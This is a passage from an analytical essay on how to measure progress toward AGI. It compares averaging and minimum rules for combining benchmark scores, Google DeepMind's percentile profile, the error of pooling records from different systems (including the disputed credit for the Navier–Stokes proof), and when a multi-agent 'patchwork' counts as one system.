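Fourati also tried the measure on four models from 2025, using the results of 17 benchmarks in Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro. They cover mathematics, science, coding, images, video, factual knowledge and long documents. Fourati gives Gemini 3 Pro an average of 67% over the range of *p*. The table shows what the published benchmark scores produce at three values of *p*:

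| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 67% | 61% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 40% | 11% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 42% | 17% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 36% | 7% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads under every rule. GPT-5.1 is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean but behind it on the other two. It is also behind on Fourati's average, where it scores about 37% and Claude about 40%. One reason is that GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, whereas Claude scored 36.2%. The arithmetic mean doesn't show this gap, which matters to anyone choosing a model to operate a computer.

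But the measure also lowers models' scores for weaknesses that most people share. The lowest score in each row comes from MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. Without it, GPT-5.1's harmonic mean would be 28% instead of 11%. Most adults would probably solve none of these problems, so their harmonic mean would be zero however versatile they were. A low benchmark score may mean that a model lacks a basic ability or just that the questions are very hard, and the formula treats both cases the same way. To measure human-level generality with the harmonic mean, we would first have to convert each result to a human scale.

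Fourati accepts that the result is only as good as the list of benchmarks. These 17 leave out long-term memory and continual learning, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 67% can't mean that the model was two thirds of the way to AGI.

### Is agreement with ARC-AGI-2 evidence?

Fourati argues that the stricter measure agrees better with hard reasoning tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort about 10%. Both scores are closer to GPT-5's 24% on the stricter measure than to its 58% average. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its 7% on the stricter measure.

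The second match partly results from the scoring method, because that 6% is a harmonic mean. It is the score of GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded. GPT-4o's arithmetic mean over the 23 tasks in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* is 23%, close to GPT-4's arithmetic mean of 27% on the ten abilities. The results of the two tests are therefore fairly close whether we use an ordinary average for both or a strict one for both, so the match isn't evidence for one rule over the other.

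The harmonic mean has the same problem with zeros. GPT-4o scored zero on two tasks, and the benchmark handles zeros by adding 1 percentage point to every score. Adding 0.1 percentage points instead would lower GPT-4o's result from 6% to 1%.

The match with ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence for a different reason. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions of the benchmark measured "passive fluid intelligence", which is one kind of ability. There is no particular reason for a model's percentage on one kind of puzzle to equal its average over ten abilities. A program that can't hold a conversation or write an essay can also score in the same range as GPT-5. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one, a puzzle-solver with no neural network that got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

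Faisal reports that the winning ARC-AGI-2 score in the ARC Prize contest has since risen from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. GPT-6 has reached 95.0% on the same benchmark. But a model with full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage would get only about 38% on Fourati's measure, using the same tiny floor. If GPT-6 still lacks memory storage, its scores on the two measures differ by at least 57 points, so their agreement in 2025 was probably a coincidence.

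The 24% figure therefore has little independent support, but this doesn't refute Fourati's main point that an average can hide a complete lack of some ability.

### Google DeepMind's profile of percentiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid having to choose *p* by not calculating a total. Their protocol is to test the system on tasks for each of ten mental faculties, give the same tasks to people, and report what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

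Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed would be measured separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

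They set several conditions for the tasks. Each task should isolate a particular ability, and its questions should be private to prevent contamination. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks for each faculty should vary in format and in how hard people find them. The human participants should be a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, and they should get the same instructions and tools as the system. If a system can search the internet during a history test, for example, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

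Burnell and colleagues describe three invented profiles:

1. The system is below the human median on at least one faculty, so it has significant weaknesses.
2. It is above the median on all ten, and is likely to do well in many real situations.
3. It is at the 99th percentile on all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample on any of them. They would still want further checks, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

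Separate scores for each faculty seem better than a single total for showing what a system can and can't do, since a zero on memory remains visible. But each faculty covers many abilities, and their scores still have to be combined into one percentile. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding up the task results or using item response theory, and both methods can let strengths offset weaknesses within a faculty. Memory, for example, includes both knowledge of facts and memory of events, so a model's huge store of facts could make up for forgetting yesterday's conversation.

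They also identify three sources of uncertainty. The tasks may be poorly written or too similar to one another. The tasks may also fail to measure the intended faculty, or the model may have seen them before. And a model can give very different answers when given the same task again.

Variation between attempts matters more when a rule requires success every time. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time rather than once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its chance of answering it correctly five times in a row is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

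Requiring a minimum on each of ten faculties has the same effect. Suppose a system's true ability just meets every minimum, and it has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the errors are independent, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time.

The protocol was mostly a plan when Google DeepMind published it in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues thought existing benchmarks weren't good enough for it, partly because many of the best were public. They named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of them.

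### How many people would pass?

Burnell and colleagues say that a system behind humans on even one of the ten faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "behind humans" means below the median, we can apply this conjunctive rule to people too.

By definition, half of people are above the median total score, but far fewer are above the median on every ability. If ten abilities were independent, a person's chance of being above the median on all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, which is closer to the truth for people, the chance would be 1 in 11.

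To see why, suppose each of a person's scores is the sum of a shared part, *S*, and a separate part for that ability, *A*, with all the parts drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on an ability if *S* + *A* is positive, which means *S* is greater than −*A*. They are above the median on all ten abilities if *S* is greater than all ten values of −*A*. *S* and those ten values are 11 independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the chance of being above the median on all ten is 1/11.

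For *n* abilities with a correlation of *r*, Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, quote a general formula:

share above the median on all = E[Φ(Z√(r / (1 − r)))ⁿ]

Here Z is a random number from the standard bell curve, Φ(x) is the share of that curve below x, and E means the average over all values of Z. Even with a correlation of 0.8, only about 23% of people would be above the median on all ten abilities.

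The result depends heavily on where we set the minimum. These figures assume bell curves and a correlation of 0.5:

| Minimum on every ability (IQ scale) | Share of people who pass one test | Share who pass all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 98% | 87% |
| 85 | 84% | 46% |
| 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 135 (99th percentile) | 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |

Real test results show the same pattern. Cook, Iverson and Karr (2025), in *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*, looked at 1,269 people aged 7 to 17 who had no condition likely to affect their thinking. Each took five tests of abilities such as working memory, attention and speed. On at least one test, 62% scored in the bottom quarter and 45% scored 85 or lower. The bell-curve calculation with a correlation of 0.5 predicts 41% scoring 85 or lower, which is reasonably close to the actual 45%. Even among participants with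 above-average vocabulary and reading, 52% had at least one score in the bottom quarter.

Burnell and colleagues say of Google DeepMind's second profile that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the abilities of at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but most people could still be better than the system at something. If the correlation between faculties is 0.5, only 1 person in 11 is below the median on all ten, so a system just above the median on each would beat only about 9% of people at everything. Another 9% would beat the system at nearly everything, and the rest would be better at some things and worse at others.

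### Do we need every ability?

A conjunctive rule would wrongly exclude some people if we used it to define intelligence. A deaf person could get no points for recognising speech by ear, and a person with severe amnesia might get none for memory storage, but neither result would show that the person lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. For the senses, we can partly fix the problem by testing the same ability in another way, for example with written or signed language instead of speech. But there is no such substitute for testing whether someone with amnesia forms lasting memories.

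This supports Chen and colleagues' view that general intelligence doesn't require a complete set of human abilities. The calculation also supports it, because requiring a machine to reach the median on everything sets a standard that about 91% of people wouldn't meet.

Critics can accept all this and still say that AGI requires some specific abilities. Many definitions of AGI concern what a machine could do in place of people. We can consider someone with severe amnesia intelligent without expecting them to manage a six-month project unaided. If AGI means a system that could take over most mental work, it makes sense to require a minimum level of memory, as we do with eyesight for pilots.

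The minimum also doesn't need to be the median. Requiring at least 70 on the IQ scale for each ability would pass 87% of people but fail a model that stores nothing between sessions, because almost everyone remembers something from two days ago. If we also required a mean of at least 100 across the ten abilities, about 49.8% of people would pass, compared with 50% if we required only the mean, because people with an above-average mean hardly ever have a score below 70. The minimum would still rule out a system that combines superhuman mathematics with no memory.

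Another compromise is to allow a fixed number of failures, as Marcus and Brundage do by asking for eight successes out of ten. If we apply this rule to the ten human abilities, with a correlation of 0.5, a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of them from 0 to 10. So 3 people in 11, or 27%, would be above it on at least eight, three times as many as on all ten. But the rule ignores how bad the failures are and which abilities they involve, so a system with no memory storage and no hearing could still pass.

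### What could justify a cut-off

Doctors face a similar choice when they use a set of tests to look for dementia. *Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* explains that counting any score in the bottom quarter as abnormal will catch more people who are impaired but also mislabel more healthy people. Similarly, a cut-off for AGI will admit systems that can't do what people expect of AGI if it's too low, and reject systems that can if it's too high.

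To find a good cut-off, researchers need to count how often systems that aren't AGI score above it and how often systems that are AGI score below it. That requires a way to identify AGI without the test. Doctors can check test results against a later diagnosis, but AGI researchers have no equivalent because, as the AGI Society notes, there is no generally accepted test for AGI. They would first have to choose a practical outcome to check scores against, such as whether a system can do an ordinary office job for six months as well as a trained employee.

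They could then vary one ability, for example by giving the same model no memory between sessions, a small amount, or a lot, and measure its success at the job each time. If success jumped at a certain level of memory, that would be a good reason to put the minimum there. If it rose steadily, any cut-off would be a matter of convention. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one that is poor at understanding people to struggle with complex social situations, but they agree that researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

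The same experiment would help to choose *p* by showing whether more of one ability can make up for less of another. GPT-6 Astra's results on the games of ARC-AGI-3 are a small example. When Astra could carry forward only its own notes, raising its reasoning effort from none to the maximum added about 28 points to its score. Letting it keep its earlier reasoning added about 62 points without any increase in effort. More reasoning therefore made up for less than half of the lost memory, so a rule somewhere between an average and a minimum would fit these games best.

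## Adding together the achievements of different systems

The rules for combining scores, from averages to minimums, assume that one system earned them all. In public arguments about AGI this often isn't true. Someone who says that AI now beats people at conversation, image recognition and planning may be adding up the records of three different systems. Here is an invented example:

| | Language | Vision | Planning | Average |
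|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 20 | 20 | 43 |
| System B | 20 | 90 | 20 | 43 |
| System C | 20 | 20 | 90 | 43 |
| Best result on each test | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average person | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each system is worse than the average person at two of the three skills, and its average of 43 is below the human 50. Yet the row of best results, seen alone, would make AI look far ahead of people at everything. The average of the best results can never be lower than the best single system's average, and the two are equal only if one system leads or ties on every test.

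The error grows as more systems take the tests. Suppose ten systems, none more able than an average person, take tests that use the IQ scale, and each score is an independent draw from the human bell curve. The best score on each test will average about 123. With a hundred such systems, it will average about 138. The error is smaller for real language models because their scores aren't independent. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so the same few lead many of the rankings.

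PlanBench, a test of planning, gives a real example. It has eight kinds of problem, such as stacking blocks in a specific order or transporting packages, with 45 problems of each kind. Stanford HAI presents results for three language models and LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible states. These are the totals over all eight kinds:

| System | Problems solved, out of 360 |
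|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| LAMA | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 |
| Gemini | 155 |
| Best result on each kind of problem | 254 |

GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner problems and LAMA solved 15, but on the Rovers problems GPT-5 solved 14 and LAMA solved 34. Adding up the best result on each kind of problem gives a total 24% higher than the best of the four systems achieved.

### The AI Index chart

A chart in Stanford's annual AI Index makes this error easy. It covers 11 benchmarks from 2012 to 2025, including image classification, reading comprehension, competition mathematics and computer use, and shows each year's best model score as a percentage of the human baseline. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* describes AI as exceeding that baseline "on several benchmarks". That is true of AI as a field, but it doesn't mean that any one system has done so.

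The chart labels its lines with the names of benchmarks, not systems. Rankings and text elsewhere in the 2026 edition identify some of the leaders:

| Benchmark | Leading system | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | OpenAI's o3 in 2024, not named for 2025 | 87.7% in 2024, 93.0% in 2025 | 81.2% (expert validators) |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 88.2% | 88.6% (best human expert) |
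| OSWorld (computer use) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | About 72% (computer science students) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | – |

The chart ends in 2025 and some of these rankings run to February 2026, so the last point on a line may belong to a slightly earlier model. Even so, the four lines include systems from three companies. The chart's early image classifiers were even narrower, since they sorted photographs into categories and couldn't answer science questions.

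The human line also combines different people. It represents validators with expertise in a science on one benchmark, the best expert on another and computer science students on a third. Few people would reach 100% on all of them. ARC Prize's figure of 100% for people similarly pools the successes of many players.

The percentages are also easy to misread. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* repeats the finding that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Here, 100% means matching the human baseline, not fixing every software fault in the test, and the best model in Stanford HAI's ranking fixed 76.8% of the faults.

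For the newest models, combining the records exaggerates what a single system can do less than we might expect. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.6% on MMMU and 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified, within about a point of the leader on each, so it could replace both record holders with little loss. The differences are much larger on ClockBench, which tests whether models can read analogue clocks. GPT-5.4 got 50.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 8.9%, compared with about 90% for people. Plotting each system's results on every benchmark would show whether each top score is typical or comes from one unusual model.

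### The Navier–Stokes proof and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, some people credited one model with another system's achievement. The release of GPT-6 Astra led Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang to say that AGI had arrived. Days later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The proof shows that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time.

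OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system, although the headline of Thai PBS's *เมื่อ GPT-6 สามารถแก้ปัญหาโจทย์ Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize ได้สำเร็จ* (2026) credits GPT-6. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the internal system was a group of 10,000 agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians and running on a model that the public can't use. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had been training that model since late August and considers it significantly better at mathematics than Astra. After the system produced the proof, Astra spent 17 hours putting it into Lean.

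The AGI Society points out that abilities several AI systems have shown between them aren't necessarily abilities that Astra has shown. The proof is still relevant to Brockman's broader belief that OpenAI had reached AGI, because the internal model belongs to OpenAI. But that model would need its own scores for computer use and unfamiliar games, rather than Astra's, to be called AGI.

Mistakenly crediting Astra with the proof also has a limited effect on the case for it. The mistake exaggerates Astra's ability in mathematics, where it was already very strong, but adds nothing to the evidence about its weaker abilities. Astra had already scored 97.6% on research-level mathematics problems, and OpenAI says it had helped solve long-standing open ones.

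Even the internal system's share of the credit is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see this work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that its models benefited from de-identified data about how the two mathematicians had used its products, but it can't exclude the possibility.

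### Testing a model or a whole system

Adding up the scores of different systems is a mistake unless something connects them into a single system that could achieve the combined score. The simplest connection is a router, a program that sends each task to the part most likely to do it well.

Suppose we put a router in front of GPT-5 and LAMA and give it the PlanBench problems. If it always chose the better of the two for each kind of problem, it would solve 254. If it always chose the worse one, it would solve 155. If it chooses correctly for a share *q* of each kind of problem, it will on average solve:

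254q + 155(1 − q) = 155 + 99q

A router that chose by tossing a coin would solve about 204.5, no better than either system alone. One that chose correctly 90% of the time would solve about 244, so the whole gain comes from choosing well. Choosing well should be easy with the standard problem descriptions, but harder in a version of the test that scrambles them to disguise their structure, where GPT-5's own total fell to 152.

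In Google DeepMind's proposal for measuring progress toward AGI, Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, for two practical reasons. First, developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside, and testers may be unable to separate the parts. Second, a test of the model alone would poorly predict how the system performs when people use it. For example, when OpenAI released Astra, it also updated the Codex harness, and it reports that the two together complete computer tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the previous set-up. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also consists of connected modules with different functions.

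They admit that testing whole systems has drawbacks. A model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, which they say is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Tools can also replace the ability a test is supposed to measure, which is why psychologists usually restrict the tools people can use.

The comparison with the brain is limited because people bring the same brain to every test, while a developer can change a model's harness between tests. Suppose one model scores (90, 20, 20) with the first harness, (20, 90, 20) with the second and (20, 20, 90) with the third. Reporting its best score on each test would give (90, 90, 90), repeating the original error with a single model. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 also belong to different set-ups, so a profile of Astra should use one set-up throughout.

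Stanford HAI's SWE-bench ranking avoids this problem by using results from the same agent workflow for every model, so that differences in score come from the models. This method is better for comparing models, but a company that wants to know what a product can do needs a test of the product with the harness it will use.

### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that aren't general on their own but have complementary skills. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people can routinely do. Most safety research assumes that it will first appear as a single system.

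Their example is a financial report:

1. Agent A, which coordinates the work, asks agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce the report even though none of its members could do so alone. The scores of Systems A, B and C in the first table illustrate how large this effect can be if we treat them as percentage chances of success. On a job with three independent steps that need language, vision and planning, System A would succeed only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.6% of the time, and an average person 12.5% of the time. A team that gave each step to the right specialist would succeed 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If each of the two handovers had a 10% chance of losing something important, the team's success rate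 would fall to 59%, still far above any member's.

They expect a patchwork mainly for economic reasons. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will often choose cheaper specialised agents and need software to coordinate them. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, make these agents easier to connect. A patchwork could develop gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better way to coordinate them.

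The prediction depends on individual models remaining good at some tasks and bad at others. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models had time horizons of less than three hours on software tasks, but by September 2026 the best had reached about a working week. If one model becomes good at nearly everything before a group of models does, AGI won't need a patchwork. But better models haven't made teams unnecessary so far. OpenAI still used thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

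The network may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the people did only narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. This limit seems right, because if people choose the goals and divide up the work, much of the network's general ability may be theirs.

It may be hard to tell when a patchwork has become AGI, because it has no single release date. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities. They describe a possible future network and don't claim that today's AI systems already form one, so their hypothesis doesn't justify adding up the records on the AI Index chart.

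### When a collection counts as one system

A collection of models, tools and agents can reasonably receive a single score if it meets three conditions:

1. It selects the right part for each task unaided. If a person has to choose, some of the ability the test measures belongs to that person.
2. It passes information between its parts. Otherwise it can only do tasks that one of the parts could do alone.
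3. Testers test it as a unit within one budget. They fix its parts and settings beforehand, along with limits on time, money and the number of attempts.

The third condition rules out running every system on every test and keeping the best answers, because someone would have to know which answers are best. Zeng and colleagues came close to doing this when they reran ARC-AGI-3 games that had low scores. A system could make several attempts and choose between them, as long as it chose without seeing the official score and every attempt counted towards its budget.

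OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run was an internal experiment rather than a product, but it shows how the conditions apply to a current multi-agent system. Many of the details come from OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The run clearly meets the second condition, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem.

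It only partly meets the third. The agents worked together for about 88 hours and used about 130 billion output tokens, so the resources used in the run can be measured. But The Pioneer reports that the effort grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000, which suggests that OpenAI didn't fix the budget in advance.

The first condition is harder to judge. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, but that doesn't count against the system, since people taking a test don't choose the questions either. Who decided to use Astra for the Lean work matters more. If the agents did, the whole chain could count as one system. If the researchers did, there were two systems, and people passed the work between them.

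Meeting all three conditions would make the run one system, but it would not make that system general. OpenAI set the model to work on all six open Millennium problems, and it solved one. To find out whether the system was general, testers would have to give the same agents a wide range of other tasks, including computer use and memory tests, on the same terms.

They would also need a suitable human comparison. Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million, although the internal model's actual cost may differ. That much money would pay for a large team of mathematicians, which is a fairer comparison than one average person. The run would still do very well against such a team, because the problem had been open for roughly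 90 years.
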